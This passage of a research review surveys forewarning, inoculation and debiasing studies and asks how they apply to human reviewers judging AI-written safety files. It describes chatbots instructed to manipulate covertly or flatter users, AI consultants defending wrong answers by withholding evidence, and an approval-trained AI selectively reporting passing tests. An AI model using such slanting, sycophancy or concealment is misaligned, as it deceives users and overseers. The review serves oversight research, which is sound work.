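Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the participants. Researchers typically told some students that their university would soon introduce something unwelcome, such as compulsory final examinations, and told others that it would happen only years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 when the outcome would affect participants soon, and by 0.01 when it wouldn't. Much of this difference comes from two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992), which found effects of −2.3 and −2.7 among students who would be affected, and one of the six experiments found a difference in the opposite direction. But the overall pattern makes sense if counterarguing takes effort that people make only when they have a reason to.

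Overseers of AI vary widely in how much they have at stake. A safety reviewer who will be held responsible for an accident is like a student facing an exam next term. A contractor who rates hundreds of chatbot answers a day and never learns what became of them is much more like the students for whom the warning made no difference.

Warned people were not clearly more resistant than unwarned people when an unrelated task distracted them between the warning and the message (three experiments, d = 0.20, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.50). In three other experiments, a questionnaire lasting a minute or two, followed by a delay, had much the same result on average. But in three experiments on topics that people cared about, a delay of two to ten minutes without a distracting task made them more resistant, presumably because they used the time to prepare objections.

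So if a reviewer clicks through a warning in the morning, answers emails, and opens the file at noon, the warning may be nearly useless. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning should also urge people to think carefully about the issue. This is easy to try, and it would have the reviewer deliberately do what participants in the thought-listing experiments were instructed to do.

### Inoculation

William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s, and his first experiments concerned beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. He expected these beliefs to be fragile because people had never had to defend them, much as an animal raised without germs is vulnerable to disease. He therefore predicted, and found, that showing people a weak attack on a belief and then refuting it protected the belief better than giving them more arguments in its favour.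 Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, notes that later meta-analyses support this finding.

Besides the weakened example and its refutation, McGuire's theory includes a threat, which is the recognition that one's opinion is open to attack. This recognition is supposed to motivate people to defend their opinion. A forewarning alone contains only the threat.

Banas and Rains pooled experiments on inoculation in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had received nothing, with an effect of about 0.43, and also better than people who had read only supporting arguments. However, inoculations that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance. This fits poorly with the theory, which holds that threat drives resistance. It is also a poor sign for forewarnings, which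 rely on threat alone.

McGuire's method protects a belief that the experimenter already knows to be right, but an overseer has no such belief to protect. A company can't inoculate its reviewer against the claim that the software is safe, because the claim may be true. The company could refute a specific bad argument, for instance that a 96% success rate shows that software is ready for a hospital, or explain how a persuasion technique works and hope that the reviewer recognises it in other files.

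Most recent work on misinformation teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques. In the browser game *Bad News*, players run a fake news operation and learn to use emotional language, conspiracy theories and other tricks. *Go Viral!* is a similar game. Other projects use short videos. According to Komissarov, one team placed 90-second videos before YouTube clips for about 5.4 million users, at roughly five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying the techniques.

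It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Of the 42 studies (42,530 participants) in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effects immediately. Banas and Rains had earlier found that resistance began to fade after about two weeks.

Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time. After a text-based inoculation, people who had received a booster session were still protected at 30 days, though not significantly more than those who hadn't. Boosters had no significant effect after a game-based inoculation. In the last experiment, which used a video, a booster that refreshed people's memory of the lesson preserved all of the original effect at 30 days. A booster that renewed the sense of threat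 preserved about 86%, as did showing the whole video again.

The gap between 100% and 86% is too small to support a strong conclusion. But even when the boosters worked, they also failed to reliably raise people's reported motivation. Together with the weak results for threat, this suggests that people lose their resistance mainly because they forget what the trick looks like, rather than because they become less wary. A monthly reminder to reviewers might work better with a worked example of a slanted file than with another warning about the danger.

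### Better judgment or more suspicion

Until recently, inoculation studies mostly reported that people rated misinformation lower after the treatment. This could mean that people had become better at telling true claims from false ones, or just more skeptical of both. The same ambiguity applies to the warned judge in the earlier example, who accepted fewer false claims but also fewer true ones.

Plain warnings seem to make people stricter about what they believe. In a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both false and true headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, asked whether inoculation games have the same effect.

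A reanalysis of five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. Suppose people rate headlines from 1 to 7 for reliability. The analysis treats them as accepting only headlines rated 7, then those rated 6 or more, and so on. Each cut-off gives the share of true headlines accepted and the share of false headlines accepted, and these pairs form a curve. A stricter person sits at a different point on the same curve, while a more discerning person has a higher curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true headline is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one (counting ties as half), so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't assume that impressions of true and false headlines are equally spread out.

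When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games generally did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. Players instead raised their threshold for judging any headline reliable. *Re-examining the bad news game* lists both effects for each study. In an experiment by Basol and colleagues with 198 people, playing *Bad News* shifted the threshold by 0.47 standard deviations and discrimination by a nonsignificant 0.09. The original evaluation, which had over 14,000 players but no control group, was one of the exceptions. Discrimination improved by 0.17, though the threshold also shifted by 0.40. *Re-examining the bad news game* also reports a new test with Indian headlines, which found no gain in discrimination.

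*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes another new experiment in which players again became more suspicious but little or no better at telling true from false. It also raises the possibility that players don't see the posts any differently and have only changed how they use the rating scale.

Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious overall.

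The large number of participants should strengthen the evidence, but perhaps less than it appears to. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford suggests that the test material might be unrealistic, with misinformation that has obvious signs of being false, but has no evidence of this and thinks better of inoculation after reading the meta-analysis.

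Part of the disagreement may be about what people learn to distinguish. If researchers count a post as unreliable because it uses a technique taught in the lesson, anyone who learns to spot the technique will score better, even if they are no better at telling true from false. Pennycook and colleagues tested whether inoculation improves that ability in five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines, some with emotional manipulation and some without. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), inoculation helped people identify the manipulation, but it improved their ability to tell true from false only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

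Teaching reviewers to recognise persuasion techniques improves their decisions only if the techniques are used more often in bad cases than in good ones. This is a serious problem for oversight, because training an AI to win approval rewards it for presenting sound software just as attractively as unsound software. Suppose the AI picks out favourable tests in 90% of its files for both. A well-trained reviewer will spot this nearly every time but learn nothing about which software to approve. If the AI did it in 90% of files for unsound software but only 30% of those for sound software, spotting it would take a reviewer from even odds to a 25% chance that the software is sound.

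When inoculation improves accuracy, the gain can be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). They were no better or worse at judging true statements for delay, or true or false statements in favour of action, so the inoculation didn't make them suspicious of statements in general.

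### Training judges out of a bias

Unlike inoculation, which teaches people about other people's tricks, debiasing training teaches them about their own mistakes. Early attempts at this training had such poor results that many researchers turned to changing the task instead.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues revived the idea in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game in which they made biased decisions, got personal feedback and practised doing better. One experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character, and the other covered anchoring and two further biases. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. Participants also improved on types of problem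 that the training had not used.

These are good results for a single session, including those for the blind spot that keeps people from correcting themselves. But a lot of bias remains, since a reduction of 24% corresponds to a residual effect of about 0.76. A bare warning about an anchor left less, about half, but the comparison isn't fair because the warned students had just read about the mistake they were about to make, while the trained participants had to recognise it weeks later.

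People also become careful when they know they are being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to avoid this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told that the two were connected. Some happened to be scheduled for the training before the case and others after it. Those trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that a biased reading of the evidence favoured.

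The *Challenger* case is fairly similar to the safety reviewer's problem, because both involve deciding whether a system is safe when the data seem to support going ahead. But the schedule, rather than random assignment, determined which students were trained first, and nobody had chosen the data to fool them.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet reviewed the wider evidence in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021). They found only 12 adequate studies that had checked for an effect after at least two weeks, nearly all of which tested games, and only one that had looked at transfer. Most of the 12 found a lasting effect, but the reviewers concluded that there was still too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

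Professional experience does not guarantee protection against bias either. Gao (2026), in *The debiasing paradox*, cites an experiment in which legal professionals resisted biases better than laypeople where legal standards were settled, but no better where they were ambiguous and changing. Gao also cites evidence that a prosecutor's recommendation pulls judges' sentences towards it even when experienced judges consciously dismiss it as one side's position. People who approve AI systems work mostly without settled standards, and they may not learn for years whether an approval was a mistake.

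### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested an older, much simpler method on people with strong views on the death penalty. Such people tend to find fault with studies that contradict them and accept studies that agree with them, so they become more convinced after reading a mixture of both.

The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more. In another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

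An instruction to be unbiased, like many warnings, gives people a goal but no method, and most of them believe they are already being fair. Considering the opposite gives them a specific step they can take whether or not they feel biased. In Brenner and colleagues' study, people who read one-sided legal arguments benefited from a similar step, in which they had to rate how strong the missing side's case would be.

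The useful question for the safety reviewer would be, "If this software were unsound, could the AI still have produced this file?" This leads the reviewer to consider how likely the file would be if the software were unsound, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that the file doesn't highlight, and then to ask how many tests the AI ran.

### Techniques that nobody has taught

Training can cover only the tricks that its designers know about, though there is some evidence that it also protects against others. Banas and Rains found that inoculated people also resisted arguments that the inoculation had not mentioned, which researchers call umbrella protection, but those arguments attacked the same belief. Morewedge and colleagues' participants did better on unfamiliar problems, but those problems involved the same bias. Neither result shows that someone who has learned to spot a selective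 list of tests will notice a misleading chart. The vocational students who learned to call a cut-off axis misleading never called three-dimensional effects misleading.

Komissarov proposes inoculating people against AI by letting students experience a chatbot's flattery and confident mistakes in a course, not just hear about them. The support so far consists of informal classroom observations, and Komissarov describes the approach as untested for AI. Unlike in McGuire's proposal, students have no existing belief to protect and must instead learn when to trust the AI.

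A lesson could even make people less alert to whatever it leaves out. A reviewer with a checklist of eight known tricks may well treat a file that contains none of them as clean. Gao studied 217 Chinese court rulings on a type of investment contract, most of them influenced by 2019 official guidance that set out the steps of the analysis. Nearly half of the rulings followed the prescribed steps without properly fitting them to the facts or considering alternatives, compared with about a quarter of 42 rulings on private loans. The two kinds of case differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the guidance caused the difference.

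A fixed lesson against human propaganda can stay useful for years because the same tricks recur. An AI trained on the approval of inoculated judges is a harder case, because training would make the tricks they recognise rarer and the ones they miss more common. The company could keep updating its lessons with files that fooled trained reviewers, but to identify those files, it would need a way to check the software that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

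## Experiments that warned people about an AI system

Most research on warnings and inoculation studied persuasion by people. Later experiments, some with thousands of participants, studied persuasion by AI systems, and their results look contradictory. Two research teams found that a warning roughly halved an AI's influence. Others found that warnings lowered people's opinion of the AI without clearly reducing its influence.

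### Labels that only identify the AI

The simplest warning is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written their message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Each policy's message was the same in all three groups.

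On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points further than people who saw no label, with an interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label therefore removed at most about a fifth of the effect. The word "expert" may have weakened the warning because it makes the source sound credible.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that a plainer label did no better. They ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began to require chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Each of the 1,500 British participants talked with a campaign's chatbot, which used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. Some saw no disclosure, while others saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before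 the chat and a banner throughout it. For the rest, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

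Almost everyone who saw the plain label remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the label failed because it added nothing to what people already knew. In all three groups, 98–99% of participants said they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because many readers in the earlier study would not have known without the label that an AI wrote the message. Only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought that an AI had written it, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label, yet both groups' views shifted equally. An argument for paying student athletes looks about as good whoever wrote it, so learning that an AI wrote it gives readers little reason to resist it. The safety reviewer, who knows from the start that an AI wrote the file,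 would gain even less from such a label.

### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Quoting the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Participants who read the instructions argued back more during the conversation and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This fits counterarguing better than reactance. However, the researchers measured these reactions after they measured attitudes, so the researchers can't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

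A much more general warning worked about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and "may present information in a biased or selective way". All participants then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each of 1,216 people in the second.

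Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). People's trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment also tested whether it helps to know which side the AI will argue for. Some participants read the general warning and also learned whether the chatbot would try to make them agree or disagree with the question. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a negligible difference. But the chatbot argued openly, so participants could probably work out its position from its first message.

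The figure of one half is less exact than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by 8.4 points. That is a reduction of only a quarter, though this figure is also rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

But the percentages may also understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbots always argued against extreme answers. Some of the 8.4 points would therefore have appeared without any persuasion, and no warning could have removed them.

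### Flattery and shared writing

Chatbots can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and side with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

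The experiment had four groups, which differed in the banner shown above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw only "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on any outcome. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning and a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

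Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The data don't quite support the study's title. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter, but the intervals include reductions of up to 0.2 in people's sense of being right. Everyone also talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them in the first place. If it raised their sense of being right by 0.3 standard deviations, a warning that halved its influence would lower that sense by 0.15, which the data don't exclude. A reduction as large as the 0.25 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found looks unlikely.

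Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), where warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

A possible reason is that participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for with a warning as without one. If that feeling is what makes people surer of themselves, telling them that the chatbot isn't objective won't help much. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it still affects behaviour when people recognise it as insincere.

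Biased autocomplete suggestions are even harder to resist. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their text. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

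The suggestions had more influence as autocomplete than as static text, so part of the effect came from people working the biased ideas into their own writing. Even a warned person who can argue with a chatbot would find it odd to argue with a paragraph they had just written. A safety reviewer would have the same problem if they let an AI help write the assessment of its own software.

### Alerts during the conversation

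People may forget a warning before they need it, so two research teams have built tools that intervene during the conversation with the AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging users towards high-risk decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

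Participants without these alerts moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, while those with them moved 3.3 points. Taking zero as the control level, the residual effect is 0.22, the lowest in any of these experiments. The alerts did not make people less sure of their beliefs, as confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups.

The tags also relied on information that a real detector wouldn't have. The chatbot had to choose and record a tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that record. An overseer can't count on an AI that slants evidence to report its tactics honestly. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and a language model agreed with them little more often than chance.

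Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a tool that works independently of the chatbot it monitors. A separate model reads the conversation, and an animated dog barks when the model detects one of five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The researchers tested the tool on 150 people, with only 30 in each group. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation, and the chatbot tried to steer ten of their choices.

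| Protection | Steered choices in which people followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Live alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts differed significantly from no protection, but they may not work better than a briefing, because a difference between 54% and 60% could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The evidence is clearer that requiring a written reply didn't add the protection the researchers had predicted.

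In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. Half of the people without protection chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. Yet the alerts did not make people better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any message that looked suspicious, and 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Afterwards, all groups reported about the same awareness of manipulation.

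The alerts worked even though the detector made mistakes. In the group with dismissible alerts, its classifications differed from the experimenters' script on five of the chatbot's 28 replies on average, mostly because it flagged replies that the script classed as harmless.

### Were the warned people more accurate?

Most of these experiments can't show whether the warnings improved participants' judgment. Questions about housing policy have no correct answer against which to score judgments. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how accurate the messages were, but this measured perceived accuracy, not whether participants could tell true claims from false ones. Smith and colleagues tested only a harmful chatbot, so a participant who ignored all of its advice would have looked perfectly protected.

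AI Watchdog's hotel choice comes closer, because participants could look up the prices and ratings. But for most of the other choices, the researchers counted any refusal of the chatbot's suggestion as resistance. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the general problem and call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

One small experiment did use questions with right answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 students in their last year of school in Estonia spent about four minutes on a text about how ChatGPT works, its weaknesses and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Another 17 students read only a short general introduction. All of them then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of which it had answered wrongly.

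| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right decisions about whether to use the answer | 62.5% | 57% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The lesson made students reject correct answers almost twice as often, a statistically significant increase. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but that change was not significant. Sensitivity (d′), calculated here from the group averages, fell. With 36 students that fall is only suggestive, but there is no sign that the lesson helped students tell correct answers from wrong ones.

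Students also seldom found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong answer 69 times and solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases, even though they were choosing from four options. Similarly, a safety reviewer may be right to distrust a file and still not know whether the software is safe.

Other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel's (2023) five-minute text and Bo and colleagues' (2024) reminders to verify answers, both of which reduced over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Their warning is unusual because it helps people decide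 which answers to doubt, whereas a general warning can only make them doubt every answer a little more.

An experiment on deepfakes, realistic AI-generated videos of things that never happened, illustrates how general doubt can lead people to distrust real videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% marked just the single fake, while nearly half marked more than one video as fake.

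A deepfake can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read an explicit statement that the video was a deepfake. The confession still influenced those who had been warned, much as a retracted news report continues to influence its readers.

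### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because their warnings said different things. Identifying the AI as an AI did not detectably change its influence in three large experiments, so a warning probably has to describe what the AI is trying to do or how it behaves. But such a description isn't enough, since the banners about sycophancy described the chatbot's behaviour exactly and the people using biased autocomplete learned about the bias. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce an AI's influence on what people chose.

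It also seems to matter whether people can see the influence. Fewer than one in four of those shoppers noticed that the AI was steering them, and most users of the autocomplete didn't notice its influence either. The chatbots in the political experiments, by contrast, argued openly. But noticing can't be the only factor, because AI Watchdog's alerts changed people's choices without making them flag more manipulation. In another experiment on consumer choices, people who correctly identified the steering still often picked the promoted product. Visible persuasion may be easier to resist mainly because people can rebut an explicit argument, such as one about housing, but can't rebut a friendly tone or an autocomplete suggestion.

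Whether the chatbot disagrees or agrees with people may matter even more. Wood and Quinn described warned people as defending the opinion they already hold. That helps them resist a chatbot that disagrees with them, but it backfires with one that says they were right all along, because resisting it means giving up their own opinion. The same reaction could explain why the warning worked in Orchinik and Rand's study, where the chatbots argued against all but the most moderate views, and did so little in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

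Two results don't fit this explanation well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that disclosure worked differently on people who already supported the policy. Participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment began with weak opinions on the topics they discussed, and the alerts still removed most of the influence. A cleaner test would give all participants the same warning and issue, and vary only whether the chatbot agrees with them.

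Whether the question is factual explains less about when forewarning works, since warnings and lessons have sometimes helped and sometimes failed on factual tasks. But resisting the AI on a factual task can lead to a wrong answer, as when a student rejects the correct solution to a puzzle, whereas someone who keeps their old view on housing can't be marked down for it.

The safety reviewer faces a mixture of these conditions, because they can see the AI's claims but not the choice of tests. If the reviewer is sceptical, the file conflicts with their view. If a deadline is close and they hope to approve the software, the file supports what they want to believe, and a warning that makes people defend their opinions could do more harm than good.

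### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Most of these experiments guaranteed that participants would encounter the persuasion under study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people who used a chatbot largely for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built chatbot, and after four weeks they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

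For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It brought this up only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

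The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect among those whom the covert persuasion reached was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also played a part, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

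Recognizing a persuasion attempt did little to protect people. On average, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, while the difference for the open conversation was 1.55 standard deviations. Yet the open conversation influenced people ten times as much as the covert one. The study did not test a warning, although all participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

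Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing for ordinary users, who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting.

A safety reviewer can't avoid the subject in this way, because their job is to read the AI's case. In this respect, the open conversation is the better guide to oversight. Nobody has tested whether a warning halves the effect of both kinds of persuasion. If it did, the open conversation would still move warned people by 0.18 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion moved unwarned people.

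The open conversation is also a poor guide because a slanted file can be long and detailed while its most important feature, the choice of what to leave out, stays hidden. Neither chatbot combined detail with concealment, since the covert one said little and the open one was easy to notice.

### From survey participants to trained judges

None of these experiments tested a trained judge against an AI that had learned to win that judge's approval. The chatbots were persuasive because researchers had instructed them to be, and training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone do. The chatbots also had not been trained on people who had read the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately did not tell their chatbot which disclosure each participant had seen, so that it could not adapt. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it rules out the problem from the coin-jar study,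 in which advisers responded to disclosure by exaggerating more.

The experiments also tested warnings under easier conditions than a company's reviewer would face. Participants were seeing each warning for the first time, and in the persuasion experiments it was always justified, because every chatbot was trying to influence them. A company's reviewer would see the same warning on every file, including those that present the evidence honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to a disclosure and respond to it less. A reviewer who took the warning seriously every time would discount good evidence along with bad.

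Trained judges know more about the subject than survey participants, have more time, and may have to answer for a mistake. Earlier research on forewarning found that warnings worked better on people who cared about the outcome and could think it through. But more thought doesn't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones.

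## What human judges do in oversight experiments

Oversight experiments put people closer to the safety reviewer's position, because the judges answer questions that have right answers, using evidence that someone else picked. In consultancy, judges also receive a warning in the rules that the consultant may be wrong. These experiments have no unwarned group, so they can't measure how much the warning helped, but they do show which mistakes judges still make despite it.

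### Judges who know the odds

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them university debaters, to serve as both judges and experts, so the judges knew from experience how an expert defends a wrong answer. The judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

The judges gave probabilities, which the researchers scored with the formula

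score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who says 50% immediately scores −1. In consultancies with human experts the average was −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The actual judges did worse because they were too sure of their wrong answers. In debates they averaged −0.89.

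Judges treated AI consultants differently. They rejected GPT-4's answer 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but accepted it only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers, and judges who caught it in a lie could conclude that its answer was wrong. When they caught no lie, they still couldn't be sure that there wasn't one, and this suspicion led them to reject some correct answers.

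Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI experts throughout. Their 21 judges had practised on 24 questions, half of them in consultancies, and had seen the correct answer after each one, so they would have met consultants who argued for false answers and then learned that those answers were false. In the main test, the judges were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

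These are early results with models from 2023, and both studies used questions about short stories that the judges could not read. But the second study did select its consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a language model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues found that when language models were the judges, making consultants more persuasive in this way lowered the judges' accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it.

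### Why warned judges still made mistakes

Both teams read the transcripts of the wrong decisions and labelled the causes. One decision could have several.

| Cause of a wrong decision in consultancy | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant | 52% | 74% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something | 20% | 11% |
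| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | – |
| The judge agreed without any plausible evidence | – | 14% |

The last row covers cases where judges were too trusting, which is the kind of mistake a warning should prevent. Since 22% of consultancies in the second study ended in a wrong decision, this mistake occurred in only about 3% of all consultancies. In about 16%, judges didn't get evidence against the consultant's answer that they had asked for or needed. The percentages in the first column are based on only about 25 wrong decisions, but they show a similar pattern.

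A dishonest consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid those that contradicted it. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. The safety reviewer with five passed tests likewise can't tell whether failed tests were left out.

Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between judges who could question the experts and judges who only read a finished transcript.

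Errors in debates had different causes, most often that the expert arguing for the right answer had failed to use the best evidence. This contributed to 67% of wrong decisions in the second study. Judges also made avoidable mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that judges had ended a quarter of the wrongly decided debates after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### An AI that is usually right

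A company's AI will normally be right much more often than a consultant who argues for a wrong answer half the time, so it is easier to trust. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom.

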